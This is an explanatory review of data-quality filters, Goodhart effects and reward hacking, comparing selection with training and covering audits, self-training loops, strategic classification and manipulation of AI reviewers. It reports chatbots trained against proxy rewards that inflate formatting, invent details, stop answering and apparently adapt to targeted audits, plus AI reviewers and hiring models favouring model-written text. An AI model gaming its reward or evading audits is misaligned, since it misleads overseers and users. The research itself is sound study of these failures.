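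The later educational filters have a similar effect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 training collections. Its classifier detected the variety in 0.03% of FineWeb documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, about 30 times less. Most of the 16 filters tested were also more likely to keep the kind of English found on Wikipedia than African American Language, particularly when the latter came from social media or song lyrics.

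These counts are rough. When native speakers checked a sample of the detected texts from another collection, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. FineWeb-Edu may therefore have removed a lot of junk along with people's writing, and the 30-fold drop doesn't measure the two separately.

### Human judgement and other languages

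Human ratings of page quality in *DataComp-LM* were a poor guide to which filter would produce the better model, and disagreement among the raters does not seem to be the reason. *DataComp-LM* also tested this using only the 281 documents on which all three raters agreed. Filters that agreed more with those ratings produced models that did slightly better on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, but slightly worse on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Most other tests showed no relationship.

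However, the raters' instructions encouraged them to look at the tests the models would face and to consider whether a document would help with practical tasks, so they were not judging quality in the ordinary sense. One of the sample documents marked "good" was a clumsy, generic article on the pros and cons of buying a travel book. The results therefore show that informed people are bad at predicting what helps a model, but not that well-written pages don't help.

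Another way to tell whether a classifier rewards substance or surface features is to test it on a language it wasn't trained on. A classifier that had learned only French vocabulary would be useless on Chinese, but it might work there if it had learned something general about good text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to filter French. It ranked French pages in much the same order as a classifier trained on French, with a correlation of 0.88.

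Models with 1 billion parameters, trained on French text, averaged 39.5% accuracy without a filter, 40.9% with the French classifier and 41.5% with the Nordic one. The Nordic classifier's 0.6-point lead is not meaningful, because changing the random sample used to train a classifier could move the French result by 0.8 points. But the Nordic classifier was evidently about as good as the French one, even though it was trained on no French examples.

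This rules out French vocabulary as the explanation, but not format. The trusted examples include exam questions, chatbot conversations and answers to instructions, and a question followed by an orderly answer looks similar in any language. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their classifiers learned an abstract form of quality or these shared patterns. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* gives a reason to suspect surface features, because even when its classifiers learned from the target test itself, the pages they scored highest were not always closest to that test in meaning.

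Another experiment by Turki and colleagues suggests that ordinary classifiers reward fluency too much. Many of the random web pages usually used as bad examples are spam or broken menus, so fluent writing may be enough to score well. The researchers instead used pages from the third quarter of an earlier classifier's ranking, which were fluent but not very informative. This raised average accuracy from 40.9% to 41.7% with the French classifier, and from 38.6% to 38.9% in Spanish with a multilingual classifier. Both changes are in the expected direction but no larger than the variation between random samples in French.

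### Telling an error from a preference

A score is in error if it responds to something other than what it is meant to measure, or misses a difference in it. The tea review's score is an error under FineWeb-Edu's own rubric. The effect of the TOEFL question is an error if the score is meant to measure how well someone writes. The GPT-3-style filter cannot distinguish reliable from unreliable news, which matters to anyone who takes "quality" to include accuracy, although OpenAI designed the filter only to find text like its reference set.

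A developer might defend other preferences that classifiers show. Someone building a science tutor has good reason to want more science and less entertainment, and may also want plenty of worked exam questions. After training on those questions, the developer can't treat exam-style tests as independent evidence of general ability. Leaving out nearly all African American Language is much harder to defend for a chatbot meant to understand everyone.

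Style is the difficult case because encyclopedic prose might be better training text, in which case the classifiers were right to raise the scores of rewritten pages. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, come closest to testing this. They took 10 billion tokens of Portuguese text with high scores for educational or scientific content and another 10 billion with low scores, and had a small model rewrite each set in four styles: simple, encyclopedic, technical, and question-and-answer. They continued training two existing models on each set, with and without the rewrites, and tested them on 44 Portuguese tasks. The table gives each model's best average, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

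| Training text | 7 billion parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring pages plus rewrites | 41.0 | 15.1 |
| High-scoring pages | 38.5 | 13.7 |
| Low-scoring pages plus rewrites | 35.8 | 13.8 |
| Low-scoring pages | 35.2 | 15.1 |

For the larger model, rewriting low-scoring pages helped little, and they still did much worse than unrewritten high-scoring pages. The original score must therefore have reflected something that a change of style could not supply, which could be substance or topic. The gap between the two rewritten sets was widest on exams and questions about Brazil, while the unrewritten low-scoring pages did best on social media tasks. With the smaller model, the low-scoring pages did as well as any other set.

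Another limit of the experiment is that Almeida and colleagues trained each model only once. The sets with rewrites also contained about four times as much distinct text, but this was true at both score levels, so it can't easily explain why rewriting helped much more at one level than at the other. They also combined rewrites in four styles with the original pages, so the effect of encyclopedic style alone is unknown.

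A cleaner test would start with pages that a filter rejects but would accept after an encyclopedic rewrite. Researchers would train one model on the originals, one on the rewrites, and one on pages about the same topics that the filter accepted without rewriting. The three sets would need to be the same size, and people would have to check that the rewrites kept the facts. Researchers should test the models on everyday writing and conversation as well as exams. If the model trained on rewrites did no better than the one trained on originals, the filter would be wrong to reward style. If it did as well as the one trained on accepted pages, the filter would be right to reward style, and developers could rewrite many rejected pages instead of discarding them.

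The same researchers could also rewrite accepted pages as casual forum posts until the filter rejected them. If a model learned as much from the posts as from the original pages, the filter would be rejecting good material because of its style.

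## Selecting with a score compared with training against it

A filter only chooses among existing pages, while a model in training can change how it writes, so researchers tend to study drift in filters and reward hacking in trained models separately. Experiments with reward models suggest that the two begin as the same phenomenon. When training shifts the text no further than an ordinary filter would, its gains in score seem to reflect quality at least as well as the gains from selection. But training can shift the text much further than any filter, and the model learns habits that selection does not produce.

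### A common scale

KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each document's new frequency to its old one, and it is measured in nats. A hard filter that keeps a fraction *k* of pages makes every surviving page 1/*k* times as common as it was, so it moves the distribution by ln(1/*k*) nats, which is 2.3 nats for keeping the top 10%. A filter that keeps pages partly at random, as GPT-3's did, moves the distribution less for the same keep fraction because it favours high scores less sharply.

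Under best-of-*n*, a candidate that outscores a fraction *u* of the model's possible answers becomes *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as common. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives a distance of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 4.5 nats for *n* = 256. Keeping the top 1.1% of a pool moves the distribution about as far. The formula is an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains, and the true distance can stop growing as *n* increases. For example, if a model already gives its highest-scoring answer half of the time, selection can move it by at most ln 2, or 0.7 nats.

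Training has no such limit. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots against reward models for 600 steps, and the chatbots ended 112 to 261 nats from where they started.

| Method | Distance moved (nats) |
|---|---|
| Keeping the top 50% | 0.7 |
| Keeping the top 10% | 2.3 |
| Best-of-256 | at most 4.5 |
| Keeping the top 1% | 4.6 |
| Keeping one document out of 252.6 billion | 26 |
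| Training for 600 steps (Wang and colleagues) | 112 to 261 |

Olmo 3's developers started from the pool of 252.6 billion documents, so the most any filter could shift its distribution is about 26 nats. To shift it by 112 nats, a filter would have to pick one page in about 10^49. The trained chatbots were still recognisable, however, because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. These answers were hundreds of tokens long, so the change averaged less than one nat per token.

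Selection also limits how common any single flaw can become. A hard filter that keeps a fraction *k* of pages can multiply a page's share by at most 1/*k*, and best-of-*n* can multiply an answer's share by at most *n*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-*n* returns only answers the original model could produce, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces one and how many answers are sampled. If an exploit appears once in a million answers, best-of-256 will find it for about one prompt in 3,900. Training against the score makes an exploit more likely each time it succeeds, and the effect compounds.

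Two methods can move the same distance from the original distribution but keep different amounts of variety. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the original distribution, by *n* − 1 − ln *n*, or 249 nats for best-of-256. For a hard filter, this divergence is infinite because the filter removes the rejected pages entirely.

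### Two curves with a peak

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured both methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold measure. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

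Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. The researchers described the curves with *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. This is natural because moving a normal distribution up by *s* standard deviations gives a KL divergence of *s*²/2 nats, so *d* is proportional to the shift. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
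| Gold reward | *d*(α − β*d*) | *d*(α − β ln *d*) |
| Peak at *d* = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| All gains gone at | 4 times the peak's KL | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

Here α reflects how fast gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward peaked later and higher. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite.

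The decline in quality under best-of-*n* matters for filters because it shows that selecting by a learned score can lower quality even when the writer isn't trained. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that true reward rises and then collapses as the number of candidates grows, and it proves, under its assumptions, that the curve has at most one peak.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence, measured in nats, than best-of-*n* both to improve the answers and to make them worse. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results were much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold reward. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods of optimisation. A change in wording that doesn't affect the reward still increases the divergence,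 while a small, well-aimed change can affect the reward a great deal. KL divergence therefore works well for comparing filters with best-of-*n*, but gives only a rough comparison of either with training.

The peak fell at almost the same distance for chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This doesn't conflict with the BETR results, in which larger models did best with looser filters, because those results concern how much a model can learn from selected text. Here, the chatbots write the text that a reward model judges.

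### How far the data allow a developer to go

The OpenAI researchers found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and that any given prompt makes a fraction *p* of those answers relevant. With *M* comparisons and a budget of *K* nats, the gain in true reward can be at most

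σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The first limit comes from the distance: as with the normal distribution above, *K* nats can raise the average by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. The same limit applies to filters. Keeping the top 10% of normally distributed scores raises the mean by 1.75 standard deviations, against a limit of 2.15. The second limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and, assuming independence, give no information about the others. At best, a developer can pick the best of about 2*pM* relevant answers, which for normal draws lies about √(2 ln(2*pM*)) standard deviations above the mean.

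To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained small proxies on these labels and used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, recording the highest gold reward it reached at any level of selection. With the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The plain logarithm, ln *M*, explained 99.0%, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. Tests with larger proxies favoured √(ln *M*) over ln *M* more clearly. When noise had reversed a third of the labels, the fit still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

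If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the 500-fold increase in data would raise the theoretical ceiling by only 37%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%. Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget *K* in proportion to ln(*pM*), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors. Under this rule, doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising *K* by at most about 0.7 nats, which for a filter means halving the fraction of documents it keeps.

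FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from 460,000 ratings, and the filter keeps 9% of documents, a shift of about 2.4 nats from the unfiltered data. Ratings are not comparisons, but if the same reasoning applies, having too few labels would limit such a filter only if each rating were informative about a tiny share of the web. A decline at that strength would more likely come from systematic errors in the score.

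The theory leaves those errors out. Its proxy is the best possible estimate from the available comparisons, so a larger budget eventually stops helping but never makes the results worse. The theory can therefore explain the weak form of Goodhart's law but not the strong form. The experiments also used only best-of-*n* and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers, so they do not show whether the formula holds for a model trained against the proxy.

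### What training learns that selection does not

Wang and colleagues ran selection and training side by side. They used chatbots and proxy reward models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families, plus a third family for selection only. The two proxies used in training learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate, at 79.8%. Two larger reward models supplied the gold measure. The researchers borrow the economists' word "rent" for proxy reward that gold reward does not support, and they calculate what share of the proxy gain it makes up:

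unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward).

| Chatbot and proxy | Best-of-*n*, 4 nats | Training, 4 nats | Training, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chatbot, Qwen proxy | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen chatbot, Llama proxy | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama chatbot, Qwen proxy | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama chatbot, Llama proxy | 34% | 17% | 66% |

A negative share means gold reward rose more than proxy reward. At 4 nats, training had a lower unsupported share than selection in three of the four pairs. The training figures are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so this is not proof that training is safer over short distances, but there is no sign that it is worse. By step 600, the unsupported share was much higher in every pair.

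Under selection, training the proxy reward models on more comparisons reduced the unsupported share. Averaged over all combinations, the share at *n* = 64 was 42% with 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

In the long training runs, gold reward levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, while proxy reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty on KL divergence, which kept the chatbots from drifting further. A trial run with a weaker penalty lost more gold reward than runs with stronger ones, which fits that explanation. Gold reward did fall in the OpenAI experiments, but most of them used no such penalty. When the researchers added one, it acted much like stopping the training early.

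To find out what the unsupported reward consisted of, Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the chatbots' answers, left the rest unchanged, and scored the answers again. With the Qwen chatbot and proxy, formatting such as headings and lists accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain at step 600. At step 100 the figure was −20%, meaning the gold models valued the formatting more than the proxy did. Training apparently improved the formatting at first and then took it too far. Best-of-*n* showed no unsupported gain from formatting. Answers also grew longer in training, from 218 to 847 tokens on average in the most extreme pair.

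Something similar seems to happen in larger models. Wang and colleagues examined successive versions of three public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all three, formatting became more common during preference training and stayed level in the next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

The two proxies also led the chatbots to give different kinds of bad answers. The researchers asked them plain factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist.

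| Chatbot | Proxy used in training | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident specifics, and the chatbots trained against it invented details almost every time, a modest rise from most of the time before training. The Llama proxy rewarded signs of diligence, and the chatbots trained against it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. They invented less, but mainly because they had stopped answering. The Llama chatbot's share of correct answers to factual questions fell from 35% to 2%.

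Both proxies also gave sycophantic answers, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's wrong suggestion, about the same score as other answers, although the gold models scored the sycophantic ones much lower. Even so, sycophancy did not increase in training. Training spreads errors that raise the score, but errors that don't affect the score tend to stay about as common as before.

The same rule should apply to filters. If a classifier's score doesn't depend on whether a page is true, stricter filtering leaves false pages about as common as before, provided they don't differ from true ones in some other way that affects the score. If the classifier gives higher scores to the confident tone of false pages, stricter filtering will increase their share. The experiment also shows that a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to a proxy's effects, since the two proxies were equally accurate but the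 chatbots trained against them behaved in nearly opposite ways.

### Frequent small penalties

Wang and colleagues also tested whether occasional audits could keep the chatbot from learning to exploit the proxy reward. During training, they picked answers at random and replaced their proxy reward with gold reward. If the unsupported part of an answer's reward exceeded a set tolerance, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the excess. They raised the penalty as audits became rarer, so that the audit rate times the penalty stayed constant. Independent AI judges then compared the final chatbot's answers with those it gave before training.

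| Answers audited | Size of fine | Judges preferred the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| All (gold reward only) | – | 75.7% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The researchers think this is partly because rare, huge fines make the training signal uneven, as a few fined answers can dominate an update. The extra gold reward explains only part of the benefit, since auditing 5% of answers without fines raised the preference rate to only 68.0%. Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, which is encouraging for developers who can check only a few answers. But the experiment covered a single combination of chatbot and proxy, with three runs at each of these rates. Auditing suspicious answers was about as efficient as auditing at random, and there were weak signs that the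 chatbot adapted to the targeted audits.

The 2% audits cut the unsupported share of the proxy gain from 41% to 20% but barely changed the judges' assessments. Once audits reward a chatbot for closing the gap between proxy and gold reward, that gap becomes a target too, so a separate judge is a better guide to quality than the gap.

Fines would not change the pages a filter selects from, because those pages are already written, but an audit can still show that a cutoff is wrong or supply new examples for the classifier.

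### Training on one's own filtered output

Filtering becomes a form of training when a model writes the pool, a filter selects from it, and the model then learns from the selection and writes the next pool. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate its own best-of-*n* answers, shows how to place such loops on the common scale. If the model learns each selection perfectly, best-of-*N* repeated over *M* rounds is equivalent to best-of-*N*^*M* from the original model. Four rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-256, and three rounds of keeping the top 10% equal keeping the top 0.1%, a move of 6.9 nats. A fixed pool would eventually run out of pages, but here the model writes a new pool each round.

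*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed where these loops end up. In its mathematical model, the generator is a linear regression that estimates an unknown set of true values. A verifier, which may be a person or another model, has its own estimate of those values and accepts only data points close enough to its predictions. The generator is then fitted to the accepted points.

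Filtering helps at first because it removes some of the random error in the generator's output, but it also pulls the generator towards the verifier's estimate. Yi and colleagues prove that, as the amount of accepted data grows, repeated rounds bring the generator to that estimate, including any errors in it.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the generator starts at 8. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the generator moves to 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then climbs towards 1. The generator still ends up more accurate than it began, but much less accurate than if the developer had stopped after the second round. A stricter cutoff makes the generator approach 11 faster but doesn't change where it ends up, so changing the cutoff can't correct for the verifier's bias in this model.

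The paper's experiments with real generators partly agree. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the pictures improved quickly and then levelled off, close to the quality of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or declined. In a second test, a small language model trained on its own best news summaries also improved and then levelled off. This is weak evidence about biased verifiers, though, because the summaries were scored against correct references.

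The loop can also reduce variety. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that a model trained only on its own selected output eventually produces only the text with the highest reward. This result is unstable because a small error in the reward can change which text has the highest reward. For example, if a filter keeps one style 5% more often than another in each round, and nothing else changes, the odds in favour of that style grow 131-fold over 100 rounds.

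Mixing in data from a fixed reference source, such as human writing, helps keep training stable. When each selection picks one of *K* candidates, Zhao and colleagues show that stability is guaranteed if reference data makes up more than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the training mixture. That is over half for two candidates and over 90% for ten. Smaller shares could also work, because this condition may not be necessary.

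Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can improve it for several rounds if a reliable check selects those outputs. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write small video games and retrained it on those that started without errors. On kinds of game absent from training, the share that started without errors rose from 8.8% to 42.2% in three rounds. A blind AI judge also found more games that both worked and followed their instructions, so the model had not merely learned to pass the check. When the researchers used a lenient check that accepted 887 of 888 candidates, the first round brought no gain. Even with a reliable check, gains can shrink between rounds. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the second round of training on checked answers added about a quarter as much as the first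 on easier problems and about half as much on harder ones.

A developer who watches only the verifier's scores may not notice that a retraining loop is failing. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) retrained a small model on corrected versions of the mathematics answers that a verifier had rejected. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The verifier missed the model's decline but did not cause all of it, because the retraining itself damaged the model. These results come from a single run.

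### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

The damage from a scoring error depends on whether the score is used to select examples or as a reward in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checks used as rewards. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a model could learn to trigger sometimes led to a plateau or collapse, even when they were rare at first. When a score only selects pages from a fixed pool, the pages do not change to exploit its errors.

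Zhou and colleagues used programming problems to compare the two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones. For filtering, they retrained a 4-billion-parameter model on equal-sized sets of accepted programs. The gain was proportional to the share of accepted programs that were correct. It was 7.4 percentage points when all of them were correct, 3.6 when half were, and 1.9 when a quarter were. In a further test, replacing a quarter of the accepted programs with wrong ones lowered performance by 1.6 points. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs, while accepting the same total number, did not measurably lower it.

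Wrong rejections were no longer harmless under reinforcement learning. A filter that rejects a correct program only leaves it out of the training data, but a reward that marks the program as wrong trains the model to avoid writing it. When the researchers made the check reject a quarter of correct programs, the model's attempts during training scored 0.61 on an accurate check, compared with 0.70 when the reward was accurate. Wrong rejections also seemed to do more harm than wrong acceptances on new problems, but the difference was too uncertain to be conclusive.

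These results support strict filters that discard a lot of good text, but only if the filter keeps some of every type of example, which web filters often fail to do. Zhou and colleagues kept the number of accepted programs for each problem the same, so their filter never lost a whole type. Gao's filter for web text removed books and medical abstracts faster than other pages, and training on more of the remaining text cannot make up for that loss.

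## When authors write for the screening system

A job applicant who knows that software will score a résumé can rewrite it before submitting it. If applicants do this, the software scores a different pool of documents from the one it was trained on. This problem doesn't arise with an old web crawl, because its pages are already fixed when a filter scores them.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school chose pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books and leave them unread. The paper treats this as a game with two moves. The screener publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the easiest change that would secure it. The screener should therefore choose the rule that works best after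 everyone has responded.

That rule is simple when changing features costs the difference between the new and old features' prices, as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The screener ranks people by what their current features would cost to acquire, and sets a higher threshold than it would if nobody responded to the rule. For arbitrary costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what it costs spammers to change a message. Their approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little.

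### A worked example

Suppose a publisher of teaching material gives one point for each worked example and one for each summary box, and accepts documents with 10 points. A worked example takes two hours to write and helps readers, while a summary box takes one hour and doesn't help them. Documents start with no boxes, and every author will spend up to six hours to get accepted.

Authors who fall short will add boxes, because gaining a point that way takes one hour instead of two. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes the same behaviour in general: when the effort spent on each feature simply adds up, people change whichever feature raises the score most for the effort. The table shows how three authors respond to three rules.

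| Published rule | Starts with 5 examples | Starts with 8 examples | Starts with 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box worth 1 point, pass at 10 | Adds 5 boxes, passes | Adds 2 boxes, passes | Passes unchanged |
| Box worth 1 point, pass at 16 | Gives up | Gives up | Adds 6 boxes, passes |
| Box worth 0.4 points, pass at 10 | Gives up | Adds 2 examples, passes | Passes unchanged |

The second rule accounts for the change, as Hardt and colleagues recommend. It accepts exactly the authors who started with at least 10 examples, but some of them waste six hours on boxes. It also depends on every author having the same number of spare hours, since an author with 5 examples and 11 spare hours would pass too.

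Under the third rule, earning a point from boxes takes 2.5 hours, so adding worked examples becomes faster, and the author who started with 8 ends up with 10. Hardt and colleagues would count that acceptance as an error, because they judge each decision by the person's original features. This makes sense for a school that wants to identify able pupils, but not for a publisher that wants good documents.

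The example also assumes that authors know the rule. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) lists this as a limitation of the standard model and cites evidence that people sometimes put effort into changes in the wrong direction. Keeping the rule secret is an unreliable way for a screener to benefit from such confusion. Rules leak, as Hardt and colleagues point out, and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) also gives a condition under which secrecy increases the screener's errors.

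### Features that cause quality and features that accompany it

The publisher in the example knew which feature helped readers. A real screener has to find out, and a classifier's accuracy on past documents isn't enough to show this. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, illustrate the problem with a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributors may be more skilled because skilled people like to contribute, or because contributing teaches them. Contributions would be a good predictor of skill in either case, but contributing more would make applicants better engineers only in the second.

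Miller and colleagues define improvement as the average change in true quality when people respond to a rule. If true quality does not rise on average, they call the response gaming, which corresponds to what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that produce improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which.

A filter doesn't always have to score only the causes of quality to encourage real improvement. A high mark in a programming test doesn't make anyone a better programmer, yet learning to program may be the easiest way to get one. Miller and colleagues construct a case like this, in which the score depends only on a consequence of quality, but changing that consequence takes less effort if the person also changes a cause. If the effort needed for each change is set suitably, someone who raises their score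 by one point also raises their true quality by half a point.

### Retraining on the changed documents

A screener can also wait for authors to respond and then retrain the classifier on the new documents. Strategic classification is one kind of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts.

Suppose summary boxes predict good writing at first, but less well once authors add them to raise their scores. If this year's classifier gives a box weight *w*, let retraining give it weight 1 − *kw* next year, where *k* measures how strongly authors respond. With *k* = 0.5, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.63, and settles at about 0.67. With *k* = 1, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. When boxes count, everyone adds them and they stop predicting quality, so retraining drops their weight to 0. Then only careful writers add them, and boxes predict quality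 again.

A settled rule isn't necessarily a good one. The classifier may be as accurate as it can be on the documents it now receives, while authors still waste time on boxes every year. The screener could instead look for the rule that works best after people respond, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small changes would not improve.

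### Papers rewritten for AI reviewers

Scientists now use language models both to write papers and to review them. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection software classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. To test whether authors could exploit such reviewers, Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 papers submitted to the conference without adding any experiments. They used two models as rewriters, three as reviewers and four sets of instructions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

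One of the four sets of instructions asked the rewriter to manipulate the reviewer, so the average reflects more than ordinary editing. Baumann and colleagues argue that the science did not improve, because most changes were stylistic and most of the more substantive ones were interpretations that the experiments did not support. Their argument is reasonable, but blind human ratings of both versions would be stronger evidence.

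Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, investigated which changes matter. They took 120 ICLR papers, spread evenly across six levels of human rating, and had two models rewrite each one along six dimensions in both directions, for example by making its claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. With some combined rewrites, this gave 4,200 manuscripts, which five AI reviewers scored.

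How a paper presented its evidence mattered most. Emphasising the reported comparisons raised scores by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered scores by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty gained 0.19 points, while cautious ones lost 0.35. Making the vocabulary more sophisticated or simpler made almost no difference. These reviewers therefore gave authors a reason to avoid caution, even where it was appropriate. A stricter prompt, with an instruction not to reward presentation unless it changed the reviewer's scientific assessment, lowered scores by 1.36 points overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of framing.

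Li and colleagues also found that papers with low initial scores tended to rise after rewriting, while those with high initial scores tended to fall. Regression to the mean could explain much of this, because extreme scores are partly luck. Comparing versions of the same paper with opposite framings avoids that problem, so the results on framing are more reliable. They still assume that the rewriters preserved the science, since the automatic checks covered only things like citations, labels and code.

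The gains also depended on which model did the rewriting. When Li and colleagues combined all six supposedly favourable changes, Claude Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5's only 0.03. An author could not count on the 0.45-point gain that Baumann and colleagues found.

AI reviewers may also favour papers that a model wrote from the start. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR papers with model-written papers on the same topics. Three AI reviewers scored the model-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average. The model had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so the reviewers gave higher scores to papers with no real findings.

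Unlike the AI reviewers, people who did not know who had written the papers preferred the human-written paper, choosing it in 57% of judgements and the model-written one in 33%. That comparison used only 15 pairs, with two judgements each, and the researchers had picked the pairs where AI reviewers most favoured the model's paper. It therefore shows that AI reviewers can be badly wrong, but not how often they are.

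### Model-written résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found a much larger effect in hiring in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 résumés written before generative AI was in wide use and had language models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's, without seeing who wrote each.

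After adjustment for length, tone and other measurable features, the larger models chose their own summaries over the human ones about 84% to 91% of the time, a gap of 67 to 82 percentage points. Better writing doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries even when human raters preferred the applicant's. The preference was weaker when the models had only polished the applicant's summary, but most still showed it.

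"Self-preference" may be too narrow a term. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more than half the time, so an applicant might benefit from using a language model even without knowing which one the employer uses. These models are now old, but newer ones also responded to presentation in the peer-review experiments.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, each with a human-written and a model-written version of their résumé, and the model chose four of the ten résumés. Depending on the occupation, its own versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Real employers don't receive two versions of every application, so these figures are only a rough guide to the advantage. The advantage would also shrink as more applicants used the same tool, and would disappear if they all did.

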